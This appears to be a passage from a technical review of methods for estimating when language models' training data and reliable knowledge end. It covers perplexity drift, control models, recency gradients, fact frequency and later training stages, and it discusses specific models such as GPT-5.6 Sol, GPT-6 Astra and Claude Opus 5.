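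Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) went further in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* and did not query the model. For WikiMIA, a popular test set of Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and after 2022, they trained a classifier that only counts words. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the training documents, while the best published method, which does query a model, found 43.2%. Searching the text for late dates found 52.3%.

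Scientific papers differ even between neighboring months. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that March, or a formatting term from a conference with a March deadline. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, likewise concluded that Min-K% Prob had been separating text by time period instead of detecting membership in the training data.

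This is a bigger problem for proving that a developer used a particular book than for dating the end of the training data. A model trained on no text from 2024 will predict that year's vocabulary less well, which is real evidence of where its data end. But vocabulary changes gradually, so this evidence can't identify the month, and some of the difficulty would remain in a model trained on everything.

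### Control models and matched text

The simplest remedy is to run a second model on the same documents. Models split text into different tokens, so per-token perplexities aren't directly comparable. Luo and colleagues use bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = −ln(probability of the text) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

In an invented example, two models score the phrase "Sweden joined NATO", which is 18 bytes long. The newer model gives the whole phrase a probability of 1/64, which is 6 bits, or 0.33 bits per byte. The older model gives it 1/512, which is 9 bits, or 0.50 bits per byte.

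As with dated questions, an older control model shows how much of a rise comes from drift. Suppose it and the tested model give these invented results:

| Bits per byte | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Control model | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Tested model's advantage | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

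The tested model's figure rises by 0.10, but the control's rises by 0.06 even though the control has no training cutoff in the period. The tested model's advantage over the control shrinks only after the fourth quarter, so that is the best estimate of when the tested model's training data thin out.

Testing a newer model trained on text from the whole period shows whether some months are harder to predict regardless of the cutoff. Luo and colleagues made this comparison using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on historical text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while the probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B stayed comparatively flat.

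Ideally, the second model would have learned from text that is similar to the tested model's training data but doesn't overlap with it. Duan and colleagues found that most of the candidates they tried worked poorly, partly because developers all collect much of the same web text.

The other remedy is to match the style of the texts being compared. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) uses both remedies in the most careful test of this kind so far. Liu trained the model on Chinese books that the paper's pipeline selected as written before 1840. The main test text is a set of court annals, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that recounts events from 1645 to 1911 year by year. Because the annals were all compiled in the same period, their style should change much less at 1840 than it would between books from different periods. Liu divides the model's bits per character by those of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B,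 and compares the ratio for events after 1840 with the ratio for events up to 1820.

The ratio was 1.38 times as high for the later events, with a 95% interval of 1.33 to 1.44. For four other modern models it hardly changed (0.99 to 1.01). However, it was also 1.09 times as high for a small model whose training data included the annals, so some of the increase is not due to a cutoff.

Liu trained smaller models that differed only in their training text. Adding later court records lowered the figure from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models' curves separated in the 1820s, where the added records begin. This is much better evidence of the training data's effect than a single curve, because the model's design and the test text stayed the same.

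Lüshi-1840's ratio climbs from 0.88 for the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.31 for the 1850s. The rise begins before 1840 because the court chronicles in the training data stop in 1820. The curve follows the supply of sources in the training data and has no step at the intended cutoff. It also did not reveal the later material that Liu found by searching the books, including at least four books apparently written after 1840.

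Testers who can't train their own models still have some useful checks:

- Compare documents of one type. In Arunkumar and colleagues' data, Min-K% Prob separated Fed statements from minutes with an AUC of 0.83, so a changing mix of the two could look like a boundary.
- Measure how many short word sequences each month's documents share with text the model certainly read. A sudden fall is a warning that the later documents are unusual.
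- Train a simple word-counting classifier to tell the earlier months from the later ones. If it succeeds easily, perplexity may be responding to the same words.

When the training data are public, the tester can search them directly. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the main pretraining data of OLMo 2 for up to three 14-word passages from each Fed document, choosing passages that appeared in no earlier Fed document. They found 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and none from 2023. The latest document they found was the statement of 2 November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. Among documents of the same type and year, Min-K% Prob did little better than chance at separating the ones they found from the ones they didn't (AUC 0.54).

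OLMo 2 7B therefore has an effective cutoff of September 2018 for Wikipedia, Fed text up to November 2022 in its pretraining data, and a stated cutoff in late 2023. These dates don't contradict each other. The search covered only the first stage of pretraining, so the second stage could have included later Fed documents.

### When the API hides token probabilities

These measurements require the probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies. Testers can compute these probabilities for a model with downloadable weights, but many commercial APIs return only the text the model generates, or give probabilities only for the tokens in that text.

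One substitute is to measure how closely the model's continuations of a document match the original. The tester supplies the opening, samples several continuations and counts how many of their short word sequences also occur in the real one. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) develops this idea and compares it with scores that use token probabilities. Averaged by month, the overlap would give a curve much like an inverted perplexity curve. It would be noisier, since models reproduce few ordinary articles word for word, and it would have the same drift. According to the paper, WikiMIA-24, an updated version of WikiMIA, probably inherits the original's time shift.

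Another approach, DE-COP, quizzes the model by asking it to pick the most plausible completion of a passage. A tester could adapt it to Wikipedia by offering versions of the same sentence from several different years, in random order. It is unclear how well this would date a model, because a capable model might recognize the newest version from its content and choose it even if it had never read it.

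Repeated sampling can also estimate a probability. If a model continues "In March 2025 there" with "was" in 200 of 400 samples, the probability is about 50%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough for the verb-tense test, provided the model continues the phrase instead of replying to it. Sampling is impractical for whole documents, because many words have probabilities below one in a thousand and would each need thousands of samples.

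For most closed models, dated questions are still the better choice. They need only text output, and a correct answer about a specific event is much harder to explain by drift than a small change in average perplexity is.

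## Why knowledge thins out before the declared date

A model's knowledge often starts to decline months before its declared cutoff. This is partly because web crawls contain a lot of text from years earlier, so a model can learn outdated versions of a page from newly collected data. People have also had little time to write about recent events when collection stops. This decline toward the end of the data is called the recency gradient.

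Outdated text and sparse coverage of recent events cause different errors. Disney replaced its chief executive, Bob Chapek, with Bob Iger on 20 November 2022. If a model whose training data end in early 2023 still names Chapek as chief executive, outdated text is the likely cause, because many older pages name him. If the model can't give the date of Iger's return, its training data probably contain too few reports of it, since no older page gives a competing date.

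### Old text in new crawls

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly downloads a large sample of the web and publishes the result. Many of the pages in a crawl are much older than the crawl.

Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data for copies of Wikipedia pages to measure how old the copied text was. They counted a document as a copy if at most 20% of its characters differed from some monthly version of the page. Although the data included the complete Wikipedia of March 2023, more than 80% of the copies matched versions from before 2023. A crawl from 2023 can contain Wikipedia text from as early as 2016, partly because other websites copy articles and never update them.

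The number of copies matters because training pushes a model toward the most common wording. Suppose four out of five copies of a sentence name Disney's former chief executive and the fifth names the new one. A model that only matches these proportions will give the old name a probability of 80%. Real models also use context, so the old copies should matter less when a question states a date.

Adding newer crawls makes a model's knowledge only slightly more recent. LLaMA's developers used five crawls from 2017 to 2020, and the Wikipedia version the model predicts best dates from those years. RedPajama used five crawls from 2019 to 2023, and its best-fitting version is a few months later than LLaMA's. OLMo used twenty crawls, the last from 2023, and its best-fitting version is the latest of the three but still dates from early 2020.

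These datasets are several years old, but newer crawls also consist largely of repeated text. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes an archive of German academic websites that records which texts earlier crawls had already captured. In February 2013, 92.4% of the tokens from web pages were new to the archive. By June 2025 that share had fallen to 40.5%, and the share for PDF files had fallen from 49.4% to 8.3%. The 2025 crawl still added 3.4 billion new tokens from web pages and 1.3 billion from PDFs, together about a fifth of the tokens it fetched.

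Some of that fifth isn't recent writing either, because a text counts as new if the archive had missed it before or if someone changed a single word. But universities probably keep old documents online longer than most sites do, so a general crawl may well contain a larger share of new text.

### Copies that survive deduplication

Developers use deduplication software to remove repeated text, but it often misses copies with trivial differences. Cheng and colleagues found two copies of a passage from Wikipedia's article on the Qing dynasty in FalconRW's data that differ only in their footnote numbers. C4's developers tried to remove every repeated three-sentence passage, but the collection, made from a single crawl of April 2019, still contains two copies of the introduction to Natalie Portman's article that differ only in their line breaks. RedPajama's crawl data contain the same text about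 Adam Sandler ten times, although its developers had removed repeated paragraphs.

Older versions of a page often have several such copies, while the official copy of Wikipedia in a dataset usually contains each article once. Old text therefore tends to be overrepresented when deduplication fails.

Successful deduplication can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile's developers deliberately included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and the original Pythia predicts that version best. When Pythia is trained on a deduplicated Pile, its perplexity has a less sharp minimum at an earlier date, because older copies of Wikipedia in the Pile's web text make up a larger share of the total. Both models were trained on the March 2020 text, so this is good evidence that the best-fitting date depends on how many copies of each version are in the training data.

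The order of deduplication can also matter. *RedPajama* (2024) reports that the dataset's second version was deduplicated from the newest crawl back to the oldest, so a text that occurs in several crawls survives only in the newest. The order makes no difference to what a model learns from identical texts. But if the software also removes near-copies, starting from the oldest crawl would keep the outdated version of an edited page and discard the current one.

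Old text mainly affects facts that have changed. No text from 2019 gives a different score for a football match played in May 2023, so old text doesn't explain why a model doesn't know the score.

### Recent events have few mentions

People keep writing about an event long after it happens. A court verdict first produces news reports, then commentary, coverage of an appeal, a Wikipedia article and passing references in later stories. If a developer stops collecting text a month after the verdict, the training data will include only the earliest of these.

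A simple model shows how this could affect recall. Nobody has fitted its formulas or its constants to data, so the results are only an illustration. Suppose that an event eventually gets N mentions, and that after a months the number of mentions is

n = N × (1 − e^(−a/6))

This means that 63% of the mentions appear within six months and 86% within a year. Suppose also that a language model that has read n mentions recalls the event with probability

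recall = 1 − e^(−n/30)

For an event with N = 100 that happened one month before collection stopped, n = 100 × (1 − e^(−1/6)) ≈ 15.4, so recall is 1 − e^(−15.4/30) ≈ 40%. Other cases follow in the same way:

| Age of the event when collection stops | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1% | 13% | 74% |
| 1 month | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 3 months | 12% | 73% | Almost 100% |
| 12 months | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |
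| No limit | 28% | 96% | Almost 100% |

Collection stops on the same day in all three columns, but a tester would measure three different boundaries. When N is 1,000, recall reaches half its final level for events about four days old. That age rises to 1.3 months when N is 100 and 3.7 months when N is 10. A tester using the midpoint rule would therefore place the boundary more than three months earlier with questions about obscure events than with questions about famous ones.

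For even rarer events, recall is nearly proportional to the number of mentions, and the halfway point approaches 6 × ln 2 ≈ 4.2 months. With these constants, the recency gradient can't explain a much larger gap, such as the seven months between Jia's boundary for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the declared cutoff. Either mentions build up much more slowly, or something else also reduced the model's answers. For example, Google may have included little text from the last months before the cutoff or trained the model to decline questions about them.

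### How many mentions a fact needs

There is good evidence that models recall a fact better when their training data mentions it more often. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes work by Kandpal and colleagues, who found that models answer a factual question more accurately when more training documents relate to it. Removing those documents before training lowered accuracy, so the link is causal. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a strong link between a fact's frequency and its recall in many languages, beginning early in training. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) also treats recall as a function of how often a model has met a fact, rather than looking for a single moment of learning.

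A page helps a model learn a fact most when it contains both halves of the fact, such as a company and its headquarters. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that a measure of how cleanly a model encodes such a relation correlated at 0.82 with the number of times both halves appeared together, and at 0.66 with the number of times the subject appeared at all. An article that mentions a company without its latest revenue therefore probably does little to help a model answer a question about that revenue.

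Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled experiment, in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They invented 2,048 facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and mixed documents about them into the training text of new models, with up to 1,000 mentions of a fact in each language. Without any mentions, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was near chance. It rose quickly with the first mentions and more slowly with later ones, roughly like a logarithm. The illustrative formula levels off sooner than a logarithm, so it probably understates how long the gradient lasts for prominent events.

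How well a model learns a fact also depends on how varied the text about it is. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught new facts to two Qwen3 models, either by repeating one statement or by using varied examples. After seeing only the repeated statement, the models often gave roughly correct answers to questions that required them to apply the fact, but fewer fully correct ones. This effect probably steepens the recency gradient, because many early reports of an event are copies of the same news agency story.

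### Coverage over the years

None of these studies counts mentions by the age of an event, so the evidence for the recency gradient itself is less direct. Some of it comes from *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on the annual revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies, using 197,011 questions about the years 1980 to 2022. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure. Llama 3 70B was right for 54% of the companies in 2017 but only 6% in 1995, the year from which company filings are available online. All the models tested on the full question set did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018 to 2020.

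Shah and colleagues do not explain this dip, but the recency gradient is a plausible cause. Annual reports usually repeat the revenue of one or two previous years for comparison, so each figure eventually appears in two or three reports. By GPT-4o's declared cutoff in October 2023, many companies had printed their 2020 revenue in three annual reports, their 2021 revenue in two and their 2022 revenue in one.

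Other drops are harder to explain this way. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) reports that on questions from daily news, the accuracy of every tested model began to fall faster around September 2021. The recency gradient depends on when each developer stopped collecting text, so it should not make every model's accuracy drop at the same time. The paper suggests that many training collections contain more text from before that date than after it.

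*NeoQA* (2025) reports a similar case. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on weekly news quizzes dated June 2022 to September 2024 dropped sharply around March 2023, nine months before its reported cutoff of December 2023. The recency gradient should produce a gradual decline near the end of the data rather than a sharp drop so long before it.

Many models also show mild drops in February 2023 on the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo's drop came at nearly the same time on a different set of questions, so the cause is now more likely to be training text that thins out in early 2023 than harder questions. One model is not enough to be sure.

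### Company size and attention

If the number of mentions matters, models should know more about prominent companies than about obscure ones from the same year. Shah and colleagues found a large effect. For Llama 3 70B, a tenfold increase in a company's market value raised the log-odds of a correct answer by about 1.01. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer, so they became e^1.01 ≈ 2.7 times as high. If the model knows the revenue of 20% of companies worth $1 billion, its odds for those companies are 0.25. Its odds for companies worth $10 billion are then about 0.69, which means it knows the revenue of about 41% of them.

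Accuracy also rose with the number of private investors who held the shares on the trading app Robinhood and with how often people opened the company's official filings. The link with professional investors' attention on Bloomberg's news service was weaker. These comparisons are between companies in the same year, so the growth of the web over time doesn't explain the links.

Part of the effect of size may come from guessing. If large companies' revenue changes less from year to year, an outdated figure will more often fall within 10% of the right one. Shah and colleagues got consistent results with other error margins, so guessing is less likely to explain the whole effect. They found the same pattern outside finance. When they asked Llama 3 70B how many points football clubs had won in different La Liga seasons, it did better on prominent clubs and recent seasons.

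### The decline of Claude Haiku 5.5

In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy on financial facts fell gradually from October 2025 to June 2026. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the end of both the model's reliable knowledge and its training data, so the decline occurred within the period that the training data covered.

The recency gradient would produce roughly this pattern. In the illustrative model with N = 100, recall falls from 91% for events eight months old to 40% for events one month old, with most of the fall in the last three months. Li and colleagues fit a straight line, which can't show such a bend, and the monthly scores are probably too noisy to show it anyway.

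The match doesn't prove that the gradient is the cause. Some of the fall may come from the questions, since the old control models lost three to five percentage points over similar periods. Anthropic may also have used less text from 2026 than from 2025, which would leave few mentions of each recent event in the training data, however many there were on the web. Shankar suspects such undersampling in GPT-5.4.

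The age of events can't be the only cause, because models differ on the same news questions. GPT-4o's score collapsed within a month, while GPT-5's declined over about half a year. There is no reason to think that news stories gathered mentions so much more slowly in 2024 than in 2023. The difference more likely comes from how much recent text OpenAI used for each model and at which stage of training.

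### Subject and language

Li and colleagues' separate boundaries for four subjects show how much the choice of questions matters. All the dates below are in 2026:

| Subject | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy and public policy | July | June | August | August |
| Industries and supply chains | June | March | July | June |
| Broad market movements | May | April | April | March |
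| Individual assets | June | June | Unclear | No decline found |

For all four models, knowledge of the economy and public policy lasts longest, although for Sol it ties with individual assets. The number of mentions is a natural explanation, since many news outlets report inflation figures and interest-rate decisions, but few pages record the day of the month when a share index reached its lowest point. Another possible explanation is that economic figures change slowly, so guesses based on the last known figure could make the boundary look a month or two too late. The dates for this subject are also at or near the latest month that the question set allows, so a longer test might move them.

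The weaker models in the table have wider spreads of dates. Astra averaged 62% over roughly the year before its release, and its boundaries lie within two months of each other. The spread is three months for Sol (59%), four for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (45%) and five for Haiku 5.5 (38%). We would expect this from the illustrative model, because a language model that needs few mentions of a fact knows even obscure facts soon after they become public. The pattern could still be chance, since there are only four models and many of the dates are uncertain by a month or more.

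Language can matter as much as subject, because a model may learn a fact in one language and fail to recall it in another. Gaber and colleagues measured how much a mention in one language helps a model answer questions in another. For a small model trained on English and Arabic, such a mention helped only 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it helped 5.9% as much, so about 17 such mentions were equivalent to one in the language of the question.

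To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. Facts from one copy didn't carry over to the other. When they tied half of each token's internal representation to that of its counterpart, a mention in the other copy became worth 83% of a mention in the same copy. Transfer is therefore probably better between languages that share many tokens, such as English and French.

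In the illustrative model, 100 English mentions of a fact give 96% recall in English. If each counts as 5.9% of an Arabic mention, together they equal about six Arabic mentions and give only 18% recall in Arabic. Large commercial models probably do better, since transfer between languages improved with model size. But if only the English-language press covered an event, it may still seem to fall past the model's knowledge boundary when a tester asks about it in Arabic.

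FinCutBench does not clearly show whether the language of the questions affects a model's measured boundary. Eight models have a boundary for both the Chinese and the English questions. The Chinese boundary is later for five of them, the English one is later for two, and the two are the same for one. But the Chinese questions are about the Chinese market and the English ones about the US market, so any difference could come from the subject. Sol scored 10 points higher on the English questions, although its English boundary is three months earlier. A tester could measure the effect of language by asking the same dated questions in both languages.

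### Model size

Small models need more mentions to learn a fact and have less room to store it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of an organization's founding year. If any of about 500 years is possible, storing the answer takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits, and the model can't work it out from a general rule. The number of such facts a model holds rises with the logarithm of its parameter count. The 2025 study of linear representations found that models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far fewer mentions than one with 1 billion to encode a relation cleanly, although three models are too few to establish a general pattern.

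In the illustrative model, recall depends only on the number of mentions divided by a constant, 30. If a smaller language model needs ten times as many mentions for the same recall, its constant is 300. It then recalls an event with N = 100 as often as the larger model recalls one with N = 10, which is 5% of the time after a month and 25% after a year. The smaller model's recall curve is therefore lower and falls earlier, even if both models were trained on the same text.

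The news questions fit this prediction. Pęzik and colleagues tested a larger and a smaller model from each of six families:

| Larger and smaller model | Declared cutoff | Last step, larger model | Last step, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and 4B | August 2024 | May 2024 | January 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 8B | December 2023 | September 2023 | March 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b and 20b | July 2024 | September 2023 | July 2023 |
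| Claude 3 Opus and Haiku | August 2023 | August 2023 | January 2023 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2023 | September 2023 |
| Nova Pro and Nova Lite | None found | May 2024 | February 2023 |

The smaller model has the earlier date in every pair. Some differences are within the noise, such as the two months between the gpt-oss models, but others are much larger than the recency gradient could easily explain. Llama 3.1 70B has one step in February 2023 and another in September, while the 8B model has only one, in March. If the training data contained little text from spring and summer 2023, the large model may have learned a little from it and the small model almost nothing.

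A small model's boundary is also harder to see. Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.36 out of 2 before its step and 0.14 after it. Gemma 3 27B fell from 0.88 to 0.13 at its last step, a drop more than three times as large. The small model also declined only 12.6% of the questions after its step, compared with 46.1% for the large one, so it had more chances to gain points from lucky guesses.

Perplexity is less affected by this problem, which is probably why the smaller Pythia models had the same best-fitting date as the larger ones. If a small model's token probabilities aren't available, a tester should ask about the most widely reported events of each month.

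A small model's knowledge may end earlier than that of a larger model from the same family. When checking for test contamination, though, it is safer to use the larger model's later date for both. If both were trained on the same text, the small model's training data may include test questions from months about which it can answer almost nothing else.

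## How later training stages shift the boundary

Developers usually keep training a model after its main run ends, and each later stage can add newer facts. These stages often use far less text than the main run, so the model may have only patchy knowledge of the extra months, and its curve may fall in steps. This complicates two puzzling results from 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol appears to know facts from well after its declared cutoff, while Claude Opus 5 appears to lack knowledge of the last four months before its declared cutoff.

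### How newer facts get in

Continued pretraining on newer text is the most direct way to add newer facts. If the new text is as plentiful as the old, the curve ends later. If it is scarcer, the effect depends on how prominent the tested events are.

The illustrative formula from the discussion of mentions shows why. It puts recall at 1 − e^(−n/30) for an event that the model has seen mentioned n times. Suppose the main run covers everything up to December, and a later stage covers January to May with only a tenth as many mentions of each event. Leaving out the recency gradient, recall would be:

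| Mentions of the event with full coverage | Up to December | January to May | From June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 3% | 0% |
| 100 | 96% | 28% | 0% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 96% | 0% |

With events that get 100 mentions, a tester would see two clear steps, one after December and one after May. The December step almost disappears if the tester uses only famous events, and the May step almost disappears if the tester uses only obscure ones. If a step shrinks when the tester switches to more famous events, the model was probably trained on a little text about the months after it, but if the step stays just as large, the model was probably trained on almost none.

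Other later stages should affect the boundary differently. Shankar describes a middle stage in which developers train on smaller amounts of high-quality text from chosen fields. If that text is mostly recent software documentation, the model may know about a package released in April but not an election held the same month. Its boundary would then vary by subject, and a test built only from news would miss the newer software knowledge.

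Post-training adds conversations and worked examples. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions from ChatGPT and Codex among the training data. A conversation from July may mention an event from July, so post-training could produce a few correct answers about months after the main training text ends, but too few to change a monthly average much. It probably has a larger effect on whether the model answers at all, because the model learns to decline questions during this stage.

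A model can also pick up newer facts from text that another model wrote. The other model can pass on only what it knows or is given as input. An older model trained on a newer model's output should therefore gain mostly well-known facts, up to the newer model's own boundary. This matters for smaller models because developers often train them on a larger model's output.

OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as the older models that wrote training text for GPT-6 Astra. Text they produced using only what they learned in training can't extend Astra's knowledge past theirs, although OpenAI may also have had them rewrite recent documents.

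### What further training can erase

Further training changes the same parameters that hold the old facts, so the model can lose some of those facts. Pęzik and colleagues mention this risk, known as catastrophic forgetting, as a reason developers rarely make major updates to a released model. Developers can limit the loss by mixing older text with the new.

Forgetting older facts can move a measured boundary later, making a model seem more up to date even if it has learned nothing new. On the invented curve used earlier to compare rules, the midpoint rule set a threshold of 52.5% and put the boundary in August. Suppose further training lowers past accuracy from 80% to 70% but leaves the scores from July onward unchanged. The threshold falls to 47.5%, so September's score of 52% now passes and the boundary moves to September.

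A tester can detect this by asking the original and the further-trained model the same questions about old events. That requires access to both versions, which usually means an open model. Pęzik and colleagues had both Mistral Small 3.2 and PLLuM, its further-trained version. The clearest difference they report is that PLLuM answered far more questions about recent events than Mistral, which they attribute to Mistral's stronger training in following instructions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what PLLuM gained or forgot.

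The controlled evidence is stronger for the gains. When Liu added later court records to the training text of a small model of historical Chinese, the model's predictions improved starting with the decade when the added records began. This is what we would expect if new text mainly helps with the period it describes.

Testers can also use open training data to investigate which stage supplied a fact. If OLMo 2 could recite a Federal Reserve statement from mid-2023, a tester would first check the data from its second pretraining stage, because Arunkumar and colleagues found no Fed documents from 2023 in the first-stage data.

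### When a curve has several steps

Using PELT, Pęzik and colleagues found at least two steps for 22 of the 35 models they tested. They suggest that these steps may correspond to different training stages.

GPT-3.5 Turbo plausibly learned about some events after its declared cutoff from text in a later training stage. The January 2024 version averaged 1.40 out of 2 until its scores first dropped on 17 September 2021, the month OpenAI declares as its cutoff. Its scores dropped again on 9 April 2022, so the model must still have been answering some questions about the months in between. No other model in the table has a drop in September 2021, so the questions are unlikely to have caused it.

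The case of Claude Sonnet 4 is much weaker. Its average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main pretraining text may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a limited amount of text running to late 2024.

An older Claude model knew more about 2023 than Sonnet 4 did. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.62 until its first step in September 2023. If Sonnet 4's main text ended in February 2023, Anthropic would have built a model released in May 2025 on older text than it had used a year before, which is possible but would be a strange choice.

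The refusals also matter. Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of the questions in the first period and 46.8% in the second. If a declined question scores zero, the average score on the questions it did answer was

first period: 1.25 / (1 − 0.287) ≈ 1.75

second period: 0.93 / (1 − 0.468) ≈ 1.75

So the model's answers were equally good in both periods, and the whole February 2023 drop comes from declining more often. The model may have declined more because it learned fewer facts from the second period, or because post-training made it more cautious about recent events it did know. A four-option test without an "I don't know" choice would help distinguish these two explanations.

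The result is different for gpt-oss-120b. The same calculation gives 0.77 before its September 2023 step and 0.28 after it, so the answers themselves got worse.

Sonnet 4's first step is one of eleven that fall on 19 or 26 February 2023, and the others include models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and Amazon. This is the strongest reason to doubt that it marks a training stage. Seventeen of the 35 models have their first step between 22 January and 2 April 2023, so the likely cause is something the models share, either the questions or the web text. This is an inference from the table that Pęzik and colleagues don't draw themselves.

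Harder questions can't fully explain the step in early 2023, because Grok 4 doesn't have one. It averaged 1.67 from the start of 2021 until November 2024. GPT-4o has no step either, but GPT-4o mini does, although OpenAI declares the same cutoff for both. Less web text from early 2023 onward would fit this pattern, because a strong model needs fewer mentions to learn a fact. A tester should check whether other developers' models have the same step before attributing it to one model's training.

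### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 16 February 2026. Shankar, who had tested the GPT-5.6 family by August 2026, puts the family's boundary near the end of February. Li and colleagues put Sol's boundary in June.

Most of this disagreement arises because Shankar uses the midpoint of the decline, while Li and colleagues use the first month in which accuracy has reached its low level. They found that Sol's accuracy began to fall after November 2025. The midpoint between mid-November and mid-June is about 1 March, almost exactly Shankar's date. For the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, the decline runs from October to June, so the midpoint is in mid-February.

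The June date is also less certain than it looks. Li and colleagues' window for Sol ended in July 2026, the month Sol was released, and their fit required the low plateau to last at least two months, so June was the latest date it could give. When they required three months, the date moved to May, again the latest possible. Because the estimate moved with the latest date allowed, it is a poor guide to when the decline ended.

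Resampling the questions suggests that the decline ended before June. Only 32.9% of the repetitions gave June again, and about half gave March or April. The US market questions alone give March. If March is the first month at the low level, the decline ended about when OpenAI says it should have.

Sol's training data may still include some later text. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) found no public training summary for Sol in August, so outsiders can't check when OpenAI last collected data for it. But a long, straight decline and a strong model's good guesses are enough to explain the measurements without any later text.

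Li and colleagues' earnings test shows how good those guesses can be. For results published between July and October 2026, Sol gave a company's earnings per share within the allowed error 31.3% of the time. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, so it could have known almost none of these results. When the researchers supplied recent financial reports and asked for a forecast of the same figures, Sol was right 32.3% of the time. The old control model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 4.0% without the reports. Subtracting the control's score would leave about 27 points that look like knowledge but probably come almost entirely from guessing.

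### GPT-6 Astra

Astra's June boundary is far more secure. All 1,000 repetitions produced a date within a month of June, and 97.4% produced June itself. The questions ran to September, so the end of the question window didn't affect the estimate. The Chinese and US questions also give the same month.

The averages that Li and colleagues publish also show how sharp the fall was. Astra averaged 62.2% over the 13 months from September 2025 and 53.8% over the last nine of them. The first four months must therefore have averaged

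(13 × 62.2 − 9 × 53.8) / 4 ≈ 81%

The last four months were 50.2 points lower, at about 31%, which leaves an average of about 72% for January to May 2026. Astra clearly knew a lot about the first five months of the year and little about the summer.

A boundary in June means that May was the last month above the low level, one month after Astra's declared cutoff of 30 April. According to OpenAI's summary, the web crawl for Astra ran to approximately May 2026, so Astra probably learned about May from ordinary web pages. The declared date may describe the last month with full coverage, or OpenAI may have chosen a cautious date.

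The summary also says that OpenAI collected some of the training data as late as 6 August. The scores show little sign of this. The average from June to September is 31%, above the 25% expected from blind guessing, and with 800 questions the difference is too large to be luck. If the whole difference came from knowledge, Astra would know about 8% of the facts. Forecasting could easily account for the difference instead, given how well Sol guessed.

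The large falls in accuracy make it unlikely that the two OpenAI models used web search, but other test settings could have affected their results. Li and colleagues ran the models through Codex in October, while Shankar used the companies' official APIs, and the two could differ in hidden instructions or model version. However, the two studies' dates for Sol agree when the same rule is applied to both, which leaves no difference to attribute to the settings.

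### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic declares that Opus 5's reliable knowledge and training data both end in May 2026, but Shankar found that the model knew no more than models with a January cutoff.

Those models include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says all three were trained on data up to January 2026. Shankar's eight-option Wikipedia quiz and the follow-up questions about software packages both pointed to the early boundary.

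A difference in rules can't explain this as it did for Sol. Shankar's midpoint rule would give an early date if Opus 5 knew a little about February to May, but its scores for those months should still have been above those of the January models. In the example with a tenth of the usual mentions, recall of ordinary events was 28%. On an eight-option quiz that would give

12.5% + 0.28 × 87.5% = 37%

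This is far enough above the 12.5% expected from guessing that a tester should notice it. If Opus 5 knew only 5% of the facts, it would score about 17%, and a tester with few questions per month could easily miss the difference.

The recency gradient isn't a sufficient explanation either. In the illustrative model, a language model recalls 73% of ordinary events from three months before text collection stopped. If Anthropic had collected general web text through May in the usual amounts, Opus 5 should know a good deal about February.

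Opus 5 most likely shares its main pretraining run with the earlier models and got its newer data in later stages, on subjects that Shankar's questions barely covered. Shankar thinks Opus 4.7 and later models come from one run, with text ending around late December 2025 or perhaps January. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls Opus 5 an upgrade to Opus 4.8, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a developer could also call a model trained from scratch an upgrade.

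On this account, May 2026 could be the correct end date for the training data but too late a date for reliable general knowledge. The evidence comes from one tester, so the test would be worth repeating with a few hundred questions per month on several subjects. Until then, users should check Opus 5's answers about events after January. Benchmark builders should still assume that it may have been trained on material from May and later, since Anthropic's training summary reports data collection up to July.

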